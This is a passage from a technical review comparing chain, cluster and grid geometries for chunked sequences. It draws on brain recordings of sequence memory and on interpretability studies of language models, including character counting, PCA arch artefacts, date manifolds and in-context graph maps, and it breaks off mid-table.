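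The evidence is weaker than the contrast between the accounts suggests. Kalm and Norris chose sequences that differed in at least three of their four places, so the item-position distance between any two of them is either 3/4 or 1. The recoding account predicts a distance of 1 between every practised sequence and every new one. The two accounts' predictions for these pairs therefore differ only in some cases, and then by a quarter of the scale. Kalm and Norris also scored the accounts with Spearman's correlation, which can favour predictions with many ties, and the recoding account's predictions have more ties than the item-position account's.

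Kalm and Norris have a separate, theoretical argument for recoding. If someone learns ABCD and BADC by strengthening links between items and positions, the same links also strengthen ABDC and BACD, which the person has never seen. By their calculation, learning about five sequences would affect every possible four-item sequence. Chunks avoid this interference because different orders of the same items can have different codes.

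These results don't distinguish a cluster from a grid. Each point in the study is a whole sequence, and a learned chunk fills the entire sequence, so there is no second chunk and no chunk index. The study does suggest that practice can change the kind of code the brain uses, so a geometry measured on unfamiliar lists might not hold for a phone number someone knows by heart.

### A subspace for each rank

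Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, recorded individual neurons in two macaques as they held a sequence in mind. The monkeys saw two or three targets appear one after another, each at one of six places on a ring. They remembered the places for 2.5 to 4 seconds and then looked at them in order. A microscope tracked calcium signals, which reflect neural firing, in 3,609 neurons of one monkey and 1,716 of the other.

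The analysis used the last second of the delay. For each neuron, a regression estimated the response to each of the 18 combinations of six places and three ranks, where rank means first, second or third in the sequence. This gave 18 points in a space with one dimension per neuron. In the first monkey, the six points for each rank formed a ring in a plane of their own, and the three planes were nearly perpendicular. The population's response to a remembered sequence was approximately a sum:

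response = λ₁Q₁x₁ + λ₂Q₂x₂ + λ₃Q₃x₃

Here x₁ gives the first item's location as two numbers, Q₁ places that location in the plane for rank 1, and λ₁ sets the size of the ring. The rings were smaller at later ranks. A model with one shared ring layout and a different size at each rank reproduced the measured responses with similarity scores of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98. The second monkey showed a similar geometry for two-item sequences and a weaker version for three-item sequences.

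Xie and colleagues trained decoders on monkeys' prefrontal activity for all the three-item sequences except one, then tested them on the one left out. The decoders recovered the locations at ranks 1 and 2. They would have failed if the prefrontal cortex stored each sequence as a separate pattern. Decoders trained on two-item sequences also worked on three-item ones, and vice versa. A decoder for one rank even worked on trials where the monkey remembered that item correctly but made mistakes on others. The results did not hold in every recorded patch of cortex, and the monkeys may have seen the left-out sequences before.

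Xie and colleagues call this a factorised representation, but their sequences had no chunks, and the factors are rank and content rather than chunk index and within-chunk position. Under their formula, if the planes were exactly perpendicular and the rings equally large, the codes for one location at ranks 1, 2 and 3 would be equally far apart, which is the unstructured shape. The real planes were more like a chain, because those for neighbouring ranks overlapped more than those for ranks 1 and 3. The overlap was larger between ranks 2 and 3 than between ranks 1 and 2. The monkeys' errors followed a similar pattern, since items recalled at the wrong rank usually moved to a neighbouring one.

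### Separate axes for chunk and position

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the brain study that comes closest to testing the three shapes. According to Peking University's summary, people held a sequence of syllables in memory, grouped into chunks of several syllables. The study consists of three experiments using MEG and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp.

The syllables arrived one after another, so the input varied along a single dimension, time. In memory, they varied along two dimensions, local rank (position within a chunk) and global rank (the chunk's index). Fan and colleagues describe this as folding a one-dimensional sequence into two dimensions. In the list K T B, R M F, L D S, the fold would cut the line after B and after F and stack the three pieces so that K, R and L line up. R, which came right after B in the original line, would then be closer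 to K than to B.

A separate dimension for local rank rules out a pure cluster but not a chain. A chain can also appear to have two dimensions when a regression has separate predictors for c and p, so the angle between the dimensions is crucial. Peng and colleagues, who compare their own results with this study, describe its two dimensions as orthogonal, which a chain can't produce. They also report that both dimensions came from overlapping regions of the left prefrontal and temporoparietal cortex, which would mean that the same brain areas hold a genuine grid.

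The two-dimensional geometry correlated with memory performance in all three experiments, which makes it less likely that the geometry is just a by-product of hearing grouped syllables. But attention could also produce the correlation, since people who concentrate harder may have clearer brain signals and remember the syllables better.

The geometry also appeared when the task discouraged people from reorganising the sequence into a hierarchy. This suggests that people group items by default, rather than choosing to do so only when it helps. Fan and colleagues take the results as evidence that working memory actively rebuilds what it receives.

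Peng and colleagues raise the possibility that people rely on transition probabilities instead of an abstract code for position. In sequences of syllables or words, an item usually predicts its successor better inside a group than across a boundary. Henin, Turk-Browne and colleagues (2021), in *Learning hierarchical sequence representations across human cortex and hippocampus*, recorded from electrodes inside people's skulls and found activity tracking regularities in sounds and images within minutes. Because this learning is so fast, discouraging people from chunking might not stop it.

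This objection seems stronger against the local dimension than against the global one. A syllable that is hard to predict marks the start of a chunk, so sensitivity to predictability could separate first syllables from later ones. But it marks the start of every chunk in the same way, so something else has to distinguish the second chunk from the third.

### Chunks in a stream of video clips

Peng and colleagues designed their study of animal clips partly to avoid the problem of transition probabilities. No participant saw any of the 810 clips more than once, so one clip could not become a learned cue for another. In the main experiment, 26 people watched 90 sequences of nine clips during MEG recording. They placed 65.5% of the tested clips correctly, compared with 45.1% for 33 other people who saw the clips in random order. The first group also made more swaps within a chunk (standardised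 effect size 3.18) and between clips at the same position in different chunks (0.62). The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different people and only one was in a scanner.

The brain activity during viewing carried both ranks. To test whether the two codes were the same, Peng and colleagues trained a classifier on one rank and tested it on the other. Clips 1, 5 and 9 are of little use here because each has the same value for both ranks (clip 5 is second in the second chunk). The other six clips are informative, but they need a baseline below the chance level of 33%. Suppose the codes are unrelated and the classifier identifies the chunk correctly 40% of the time. The other two answers share the remaining 60%, and one of them is always the clip's position in its chunk, so the classifier should give that position about 30% of the time.

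Accuracy fell below chance but above this lower baseline, so the codes partly overlapped. In the formula for a chunked list, this overlap would correspond to a positive k, between the grid and the chain. The overlap remained when Peng and colleagues excluded position 1, so it does not come only from a signal that something has begun.

A second analysis measured the angle between the subspaces for chunk index and within-chunk position. This angle was larger than that between two estimates of the same subspace from separate halves of the data, so the codes differ by more than noise alone would produce. However, the analysis defined each subspace from the average patterns for three positions. Three points always fit in a plane, so the analysis can't show whether the chunks lie in a row or at the corners of a triangle.

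Stronger codes for chunk index (p = 0.007) and within-chunk position (p = 0.015) independently predicted correct recall. However, every clip that opened the second or third chunk also introduced a new theme, so part of the code for within-chunk position could be a reaction to that change. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that perceptual, attentional or boundary-related responses may contribute.

### Fingers, chunks and whole sequences

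Motor sequences allow a cleaner separation of levels, because an experimenter can build different sequences from the same movements. Yokoi and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Neural Organization of Hierarchical Motor Sequence Representations in the Human Neocortex*, manipulated how people represented sequences of finger presses as individual movements, as chunks and as entire sequences. They compared fMRI patterns for eight sequences. According to a release from Kyodo News PR Wire, they first mapped the average distance between the sequences' activity patterns across the surface of the brain, then used RSA to find which level of the hierarchy accounted for the distance where it exceeded a threshold.

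A region that represents only finger movements should produce similar patterns for two sequences with similar movements, whatever their chunks. In a region that represents chunks, the patterns for sequences made from the same chunks should be close together. If a region gives each whole sequence its own unrelated code, the patterns for all eight sequences should be equally far apart. These predictions overlap, as those of the three shapes do, so PCM's component models suit this kind of design, with one matrix each for movements, chunks and whole sequences.

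According to NICT (2019), the Japanese research institute that announced the results, only the primary motor cortex represented individual finger movements. Chunks and longer sequences had overlapping representations in the premotor and parietal cortex. Yokoi calls the organisation "partly hierarchical, yet partly flat" in BrainsCAN's *the brains regions work together when it comes to skilled motor sequences*.

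Overlap on a brain map is compatible with chain, cluster or factorised geometry. One region can encode two kinds of information on perpendicular axes, as Xie and colleagues found for ranks that shared many neurons. A chunk code in a motor study may reflect the chunk's contents rather than its index.

The brain appears to encode both the elements of a sequence and the chunks they form. In *Decoding hierarchical control of sequential behavior in oscillatory EEG activity*, Kikumoto and Mayr (2018) recorded EEG while people planned and carried out sequences they had already learned. Across three experiments, the recordings could be used to decode the position of each element and the identity and position of each chunk. Only people with above-median working memory capacity had a robust code for chunk identity. Averaging over participants could therefore make this code look weak when it is strong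 in some people and almost absent in others.

### Where the findings conflict

Fan and colleagues report that overlapping brain regions represent chunk index and within-chunk position, while Peng and colleagues report distinct regions. Peng and colleagues suggest that working memory and longer-term memory for events may use different schemes. They cite Shpektor and colleagues, who trained people for two days on sequences of 113 tones. In the entorhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus, Shpektor and colleagues found separate groups of voxels for low-level and high-level positions in the sequence.

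Peng and colleagues' evidence for separate regions is weaker than it first appears. After projecting the MEG signals onto the cortex, they selected about 600 locations for each rank, of which 437 were shared. They excluded the shared locations before describing where the two codes lay. Overlap was lower among the sensors, but the cortical overlap is at least as consistent with a mostly shared network that differs at its margins as with two separate systems.

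Studies also disagree about when the codes are present. Xie and colleagues found their subspaces during the delay. *Neural Subspaces Encode Sequential Working Memory, but Neural Sequences Do Not* reports subspaces in human MEG during retention but none during presentation. By contrast, Kalm and Norris found chunk codes only during presentation, and Peng and colleagues found position codes within half a second of each clip's start. The studies may disagree partly because they looked for different things. A code for where an item belongs as it arrives could differ from the code that later stores the whole list.

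The two dimensions in the syllable study were orthogonal, while those in the video study overlapped. In the monkeys, the planes were nearly perpendicular but overlapped more at later ranks. These results can all be true if the angle varies with the task, but they make it unwise to expect a perfect grid or a perfect chain in a language model.

### What the designs take for granted

All these studies must combine many trials to recover a pattern from noisy signals. Kalm and Norris showed each practised sequence 24 times during scanning, and Peng and colleagues averaged patterns over many different clips in the same position. Noise also puts two estimates of the same plane at an angle to each other, so Xie and colleagues and Peng and colleagues compared the angle between two codes with the angle between estimates of one code from two halves of the data. A language model normally produces the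 same activations each time it processes the same text, so repeating a trial adds no information.

Most of the memory tasks also include a delay, when the items are no longer present and the brain has to maintain them, which lets researchers separate memory from perception. A transformer has no such delay, and its attention can still reach the hidden states of earlier tokens.

Xie and colleagues' account of a sequence as a sum also assumes that one population state contains the whole sequence. Their decoders worked across different moments of the delay and on single trials, which supports this assumption for the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, but they do not rule out a faster code based on timing. Huang, Zhang and Luo (2021), in *Sequence structure organizes items in varied latent states of working memory*, found that people holding a list in mind reactivated its items at different times, and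 that the timing correlated with their better memory for recent items. If items are reactivated at different times, averaging over the delay will add them together, and the result could look like one state that contains the entire list. This problem is especially serious for fMRI because each measurement blends several seconds of activity. Kalm and Norris therefore included a control model in which a pattern was just a weighted mixture of the four items, with the latest weighted most.

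## Order, counts and dates

Most of the evidence for chain-like geometry in language models comes from studies of quantities with a natural order, such as the length of a line of text, a place in a novel or a date. These studies usually follow one quantity at a time, so they can show that a model arranges that quantity's values in order, but not whether a second quantity varies along its own axis.

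### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned documents often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a language model needs the number of characters in the current line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word. It must infer all three, because its input identifies each token only by an arbitrary index number. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. They removed the line breaks from prose texts and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability.

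The count restarts after every line break. If each line is a chunk, the count is a within-chunk position, and a model that represents it does not have a pure cluster geometry. The chunk index would be the line number, which the model doesn't need for the task.

A linear probe recovered the count from the hidden states after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 hidden states for each of the 150 counts, the averages traced a twisting curve rather than a straight line. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. One component accounts for all the variation along a straight line, but the 150 averages needed six to reach 95%.

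Neighbouring counts have similar vectors. As counts get further apart, the cosine between their vectors turns negative and then positive again, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The distance between two vectors therefore stops growing once their counts are far enough apart. The curve is a chain over short stretches, but (Δt)² would describe the whole curve badly.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. A straight line with 150 distinguishable points would have to be very long, and the model's normalisation steps remove most differences in length. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. Their toy model starts with 150 vectors arranged in a ring, each similar to its near neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. Reducing these vectors to five dimensions produces the same ripples and ringing.

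The curve also lets the model compare the character count with the line width. The weight that an attention head gives to an earlier token depends on the dot product of two vectors, one computed from each token. If count and width each lay on a straight line through the origin, this dot product would be proportional to count times width. A count of 50 would then score higher against a width of 80 than against a width of 50, even though only the line of width 50 is full. Rotating one curve against the other can solve this problem. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets. One of these heads could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17 on its own, but their combined output can.

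The model's late layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a classifier based on this boundary reached an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This geometry is factorised, but its two axes are lengths rather than chunk index and within-chunk position.

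Two interventions show that the model's output depends on the count. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace substantially hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, subtracted the average vector for that count and added the average for another. Changing the hidden states within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This test used a single prompt, but it gives causal evidence, which a table of distances cannot.

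### Why a plotted chain bends

The twisting curve itself is weaker evidence than it looks, because PCA produces curves from almost any smooth sequence. Take a path through nine points in which every step has the same length and is perpendicular to all the other steps. The squared distance between two points is then Δt, so distance grows with separation and the path is a chain. It never turns back and it does not follow a circle or a wave. But the coordinate of point t on the k-th principal component is proportional to

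cos(πk(t − ½)/9)

The first component changes steadily from one end of the list to the other and accounts for 62% of the variation. The second is high at both ends and low in the middle, and accounts for 16%. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives an exact parabola. Statisticians call this the arch or horseshoe effect.

The bend arises because the method requires each component to be uncorrelated with the ones before it. Once the first component has captured the trend, the smoothest remaining pattern has one bend, and the next has two. A perfectly straight chain shows no such bend because one component accounts for all of it. An arch in a plot therefore shows that the chain is not straight, but it doesn't show that the model stores a semicircle.

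*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) calls the same problem "phantom oscillations", a term it takes from work by Shinn. Noise, smoothness over time or space, or small shifts between observations can produce waves in PCA even when nothing in the data oscillates. These waves can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and the slower waves explain more of the variation, as they do for the nine-point path.

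These waves could mislead studies of chunked lists in particular. Items 1 and 9 have the same value on the second component, which could be mistaken for a code for the edges of the list. The sixth component, which accounts for 2.5% of the variation, repeats exactly every three items and separates the middle item of each group of three from the other two. It looks like a code for position within a chunk, even though the path has no chunks.

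For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same calculation with 150 points puts 91% of the variation in the first six components, close to the measured 95%. So needing six components isn't evidence of a special design. The ringing is better evidence of one, because on the simple path the similarity between two points never becomes positive again after turning negative. The interventions are better evidence still, because they don't depend on how the curve looks.

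### Waves from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such curves back to the training text. They begin with word embeddings such as word2vec, which learn only from how often words appear near each other. The relevant quantity for words i and j is approximately

M(i,j) = log [P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j))]

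where P(i,j) is the probability of finding the two words together and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. The principal components of the embeddings follow the main eigenvectors of this table.

Karkada and colleagues then assume a symmetry in which how often two months appear together, relative to their frequencies, depends only on the time between them. January and March are therefore related in the same way as June and August. Each row of the table for months is the row above it shifted by one place, so the table's eigenvectors are sines and cosines, as they are for any table of this kind. The slowest sine and cosine pair puts the months on a circle, and the faster pairs add ripples.

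Years have a first and a last member, so their table doesn't wrap around. If association decays exponentially with separation, as it roughly does in Wikipedia, the components are still waves. The variation along the n-th is

2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)

where σ is the range over which association decays and kₙ is the frequency of the wave. Slow waves dominate again. When σ is large, the expression falls off as 1/kₙ², as it does for the slow waves of the path with perpendicular steps. The predicted curves matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

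The vectors for years have wave-like coordinates, so the curve is real and not an artefact of plotting. But it follows simply from the fact that years are less strongly associated the further apart they are, and it can arise without any task that requires it. A model may still use the curve once it exists.

Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words, then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the analysis left out "May", which has other meanings). The order survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more with December and "beach" more with August, so the months' co-occurrences with other words still reflect their order. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover it, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

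The theory explains dates better than it explains lists. "March" is the third month wherever it appears, but a model has to compute a letter's place in a list from the prompt. Models also have to compute character counts from the prompt, and they can pick up graph-shaped layouts from a prompt alone.

A model doesn't need a general scale from first to last if each ordered concept gets its order from its own statistics. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) supports this for a pretrained model, in which each concept examined occupied its own subspace instead of sharing one direction for rank. Adjectives of size formed the tightest ordering.

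### Brackets, tables and numbers

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested whether the findings on line breaking extend to the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. They used Google's Gemma-2 2B and 9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. For each quantity, they averaged the hidden states by value and counted how many principal components were needed to explain 90% of the variance.

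Bracket depth and table column needed one component in all three models. Indentation generally needed two or three, and table row needed between one and four. Numbers needed four or five. They had no clear order along these components, although a linear probe decoded their magnitude with some success.

The result for brackets in Gemma-2-2B is better described as two clusters than as a chain. Depth 0 has its own direction, and the averages for depths 2 to 10 are almost identical. When one point stands apart and all the others coincide, the first component accounts for 100% of the variation, so the points would count as a perfect line under this method. The probe results are also consistent with two clusters. The probes classified depth almost perfectly on the training examples but got only 53% to 57% right on new ones.

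Bassi and Tomar suggest that quantities form a clean line when the model can compute them from the token itself, and need more dimensions when it has to combine information from several positions. Their own examples make this hard to accept, because an opening bracket looks the same at every depth, and a table cell's column depends on how many separators have appeared since the row began. With so few tasks, other explanations fit equally well.

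Tables deserve more attention than the study gives them, because a table is a chunked list in which each row is a chunk, the row number is the chunk index and the column number is the within-chunk position. The best probes identified the column of a new cell at least 98% of the time and the row between 75% and 82% of the time. Chunk index and within-chunk position, the two parts of a factorised code, can therefore both be decoded in ordinary pretrained models. But Bassi and Tomar analysed rows and columns separately, so the crucial angle between the row and column directions remains unknown.

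Bassi and Tomar also measured how far each attention head rearranges the values. Their twist score is one minus the Pearson correlation between the values' distances in the hidden states and their distances after the head's query projection, a small-scale form of representational similarity analysis (RSA). For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. They describe Qwen's scores as 4 to 10 times higher, but these figures give ratios of about 2.4 to 3.8. The heads in Qwen that twist indentation most keep its values in order, as the heads in the line-breaking study do, but the heads that twist numbers don't keep the numbers in order.

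As a final test, Bassi and Tomar replaced the part of a hidden state in the top three components with the same part from a token with a different value. For table columns, this lowered probe accuracy by 65 to 83 percentage points, while doing the same with three random directions lowered it by less than one point. In their workshop abstract, they wrote that this patching "causally confirms" the subspaces, but in the full paper they claim only that the information is concentrated there. The weaker claim is right, because the test measured a probe's output and not the model's.

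### A running position in a long text

A count within a line restarts at each new line, but there is also evidence for a count that runs through a whole text. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the full text of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, then showed them two 50-word passages from it and asked which had come first. Both models were near chance for passages close together and reached at least 70% accuracy for passages far apart. People who had recently read the book showed the same pattern.

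The plot could have revealed the order, since a murder comes before its solution. To test this, Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, and accuracy hardly changed. The models must therefore have kept some record of position that doesn't depend on the plot.

To find it, Pink and colleagues looked at the value vectors of each attention head, which the head passes on when a later token attends to an earlier one. They averaged these vectors over each passage and took the first principal component across passages as a candidate direction for time. They fitted this direction on a document of 60,000 random nouns, which has no plot or chapters that the direction could track, and then tested whether it put passages from five other documents in the right order.

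Many heads stored position in this form while the model processed the text. Only one head in each model stood out for retrieving it: head 11 of layer 8 in the smaller model and head 21 of layer 14 in the larger. When the question repeated the passage, this head attended to the original and copied its position signal to the repeated passage. In the smaller model, an average of 64% of the head's attention went to the original passage.

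Pink and colleagues then removed the time direction from the head's output, only at the tokens of the two quoted passages. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% in both models, to near chance. In the smaller model, no other head had this effect. Multiplying the signal by 1.75 instead of removing it raised accuracy by up to 9%. In shorter tests, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B also had one dominant head each, and removing it lowered accuracy from 0.60 to 0.50 in Mistral-7B and from 0.65 to 0.60 in Qwen2.5-7B.

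Three checks address where the signal comes from. The signal grew stronger when Pink and colleagues switched off rotary position embedding, which Llama uses to add explicit position information to its attention. An untrained copy of the model showed little of the signal, so training seems to matter more than causal masking, which can produce gradients along a text by itself. A linear probe trained to predict position picked out the same heads as PCA, but this check is only partly independent of PCA. The probe's very strong penalty on large weights pushes it towards directions where the activations already vary a lot, and the first principal component is the direction where they vary most.

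Pink and colleagues call the code one-dimensional. Their intervention supports this in the sense that a single direction affects the answers, but it doesn't show that the passages lie on a straight line, because they scored the direction by rank correlation, which measures only order. The first component of the path with perpendicular steps also gives a perfect order, though that path bends through eight dimensions. The study is good evidence that a model uses a running position, but it doesn't establish the shape of the full representation or whether chunks would change it.

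### Fitting candidate shapes to dates

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare and rank several shapes, whereas the studies so far look for one at a time. Their prompts describe three people and ask a question about time, such as which of them took a bus first. They label each example with a value y, such as the date associated with the right answer, rescaled so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1.

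A candidate shape is a rule that turns two labels into an ideal distance d. Writing δ for the difference between the labels, the main ones are:

| Shape | Ideal distance |
|---|---|
| Line | \|δ\| |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(π\|δ\|/2) |
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(\|δ\|, 1 − \|δ\|)) |
| Cluster | 0 if the labels are equal, otherwise 1 |

The first and last days of the year are at opposite ends of the line and the semicircle, but at the same point on the circle. Tiblias and colleagues also include a circle with discrete steps, and versions of the line and semicircle that use the logarithm of the label.

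For each shape, supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) lays out the ideal points and learns a matrix W that projects hidden states x into three dimensions. It chooses W to minimise

Σ ( |W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² − dᵢⱼ² )²

over all pairs of training examples. The score comes from examples that played no part in the fit. It is a form of stress,

S = Σ ( |Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ| − dᵢⱼ )² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

and Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher is better. A projection that collapsed every point into one would score 0. The table gives the winning shape for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, measured at the end of the prompt, along with the model's accuracy on the questions.

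| Question about | Best shape | −log S | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest date | Circle | 2.50 | 81% |
| Season of a date | Cluster | 7.03 | 74% |
| Warm or cold month | Cluster | 6.53 | 51% |
| Duration | Logarithmic line | 3.12 | 30% |
| Year of a historical event | Semicircle | 2.19 | 49% |
| How often something happens | Logarithmic line | 3.73 | 46% |
| Time of day | Circle | 1.28 | 30% |

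The other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, gave mostly similar results. We would expect the semicircle for historical years from any smooth chain, since its two dimensions closely resemble the first two waves that PCA finds in such a chain. The logarithmic lines also call for some caution because, as Tiblias and colleagues point out, the labels in those data sets were themselves spaced logarithmically.

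With the same three sentences about dates, the shape that scored best was a circle when the prompt asked who came first and clusters when it asked who did something in summer. If models rearrange a representation to suit the question, a chunked list might look like a chain after "which letter came first?" and like clusters after "which group was it in?". But the two scores must use different labels, seasons for the clusters and days for the circle, because more than four groups can't be equally far apart in three dimensions. Scoring the season labels after both questions would separate the effect of the question from that of the labels.

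Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these subspaces by adding noise to the first-layer hidden state at the date. Accuracy fell even when they confined the noise to two dimensions found by SMDS, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Like the deletion test for line breaking, this shows that the subspace matters but not whether the fitted shape matters.

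The score has no penalty for flexible shapes. This matters less because the shapes have no adjustable parameters, every shape gets a projection of the same size, and the test examples are new. Randomly shuffled labels scored about 0.5 on the duration task, far below the 2.2 to 2.6 for the real labels. Scores for different shapes were often close, so Tiblias and colleagues broke ties by resampling the data 500 times and testing the ranks across resamples. These significance tests are harder to trust, because taking more resamples can make a small difference significant.

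The true shape may also be missing from the candidates, and one of them will still rank first. Tiblias and colleagues say that the method tests shapes and does not discover new ones. The top-ranked candidate for time of day scored only 1.28, which suggests that none of the candidates described it well.

The projection W is the larger problem for a chunked list. Suppose the hidden states form a perfect grid with axes c and p. The overall place is t = 3c + p, so W can project the grid onto a line with nine evenly spaced points. The chain and the grid then both score perfectly, so a perfect score for the chain does not rule out a grid. If the hidden states form a chain instead, the grid fits badly, because no linear map can spread a line over a plane. W can also produce any of these shapes from an unstructured representation, just as a linear probe can decode any variable from one. Testing on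 new lists with the same nine places would not reveal that the representation was unstructured.

The linear map W can also change angles. Tiblias and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional shape to the duration task, where each sentence gives a starting date and a length of time, and found duration along one axis and date along the other. These perpendicular axes resemble a factorised code, but they may come from the fit rather than the model, because a linear map can turn a slanted grid into a square one. RSA and PCM avoid this problem when applied to the original hidden states.

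## Structure learned from a random walk in the prompt

The order of dates and numbers appears many times in a language model's training data. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025; a different Park from the one behind the account of concept trees) tested whether a prompt can arrange words that have no order of their own. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), they assigned everyday words to the nodes of a graph and gave the model a prompt listing the words in the order a random walk visited them. The arrangement of the words' hidden states came to mirror the graph.

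A grid of words has the factorised shape, with its rows as chunks. But a model could produce such a grid without encoding rows or columns, by mixing each word's vector with that of the previous word.

### From a walk to a map

In the main experiment, Park and colleagues assigned 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", to random positions on a four-by-four grid and linked horizontal and vertical neighbours. The walk followed a random link at each step, and the prompt listed the words in the order visited. The model therefore had no information about the grid except which words followed which. Park and colleagues also used a hexagonal lattice and a ring. For the ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk.

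Most of the results come from Llama-3.1-8B, but four other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results. Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over its appearances in the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages on their first two principal components. With a long enough prompt, the averages at layer 26 formed a recognisable grid. Earlier layers still reflected the words' ordinary meanings. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on nearly opposite sides by layer 26, which matched their positions on the ring.

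To measure the match without relying on a plot, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A(i,j) |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

where hᵢ is the average hidden state for word i, and A(i,j) is 1 if the graph links words i and j and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when linked words have similar hidden states. It is also zero when all words have the same hidden state, so Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with standardised vectors, which gave noisier but similar results.

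As the prompt grew, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid neighbours. Park and colleagues infer that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. The timing is weak evidence for this, because one process could produce the map and a separate one could later improve the predictions.

Another experiment used words that already have an order. It shuffled the days of the week around a new ring, so that the prompt contradicted the calendar. The first two principal components still showed the calendar's circle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first but switched to the new ring as the prompt grew. The largest components of a hidden state can therefore reflect what the words mean while the model's answers follow a structure in smaller ones. Someone who plotted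 only the first two components for a chunked list of meaningful words could miss the list's structure.

### The copying explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026, ICLR Blogposts) argues that the task doesn't require a map. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each token into the hidden state of the next one. Induction heads use that information to find the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so copying always gives a valid answer.

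Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. They calculated how well a model would do if it answered correctly whenever it had already seen the current word. For n words and a prompt of length l, the chance of having seen it is approximately

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

With 25 words, this reaches 98% after 100 steps. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then much faster, and a version that required two sightings did not fit either. This rules out a perfect copier, but a real induction circuit may need many repetitions before its output outweighs the model's other predictions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the task with grids of 9 and 16 words and is more cautious. Its reference for copying indicates when a model could first repeat an earlier successor, but does not set an upper limit on what a model can learn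 about the graph.

Arditi tested the explanation on the four-by-four grid by setting the output of selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B to zero. After roughly 1,000 tokens, the intact model gave valid neighbours about 90% of the probability. Removing the 4 strongest induction heads lowered that share to about 60%, and removing the top 32 lowered it to about 40%. Removing 2 previous-token heads lowered it to below 60%, and removing 32 lowered it to about 30%. Removing 32 random heads left it near 85%.

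Removing 32 previous-token heads destroyed the grid, while removing 32 induction heads did not. A visible grid is therefore not enough for good predictions. The result also suggests that the grid comes from previous-token heads mixing each word with a neighbour.

### How averaging neighbours draws a map

Over a long walk, each neighbour of a word precedes it about equally often. If a previous-token head adds the preceding word's vector to the current one, the average hidden state for word i becomes

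new eᵢ = eᵢ + average of its neighbours' vectors

Arditi applied this rule once to 16 random vectors, and their first two principal components then showed the grid. A three-by-three grid is small enough to work out by hand. Number the words 1 to 9, row by row, and give them perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that every pair starts at a squared distance of 2. Word 1 has neighbours 2 and 4, and word 4 has neighbours 1, 5 and 7. Their new vectors are

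new e₁ = e₁ + ½e₂ + ½e₄

new e₄ = e₄ + ⅓e₁ + ⅓e₅ + ⅓e₇

Subtracting one from the other and adding up the squares gives 4/9 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/9, or about 1.17. The same calculation for the four pairs used earlier to compare the candidate shapes gives:

| Pair of words | Before averaging | After averaging | Factorised shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (same row, linked) | 2 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 (end of one row, start of the next) | 2 | 2.83 | 5 |
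| 1 and 4 (same column, linked) | 2 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 1 and 9 (opposite corners) | 2 | 3 | 8 |

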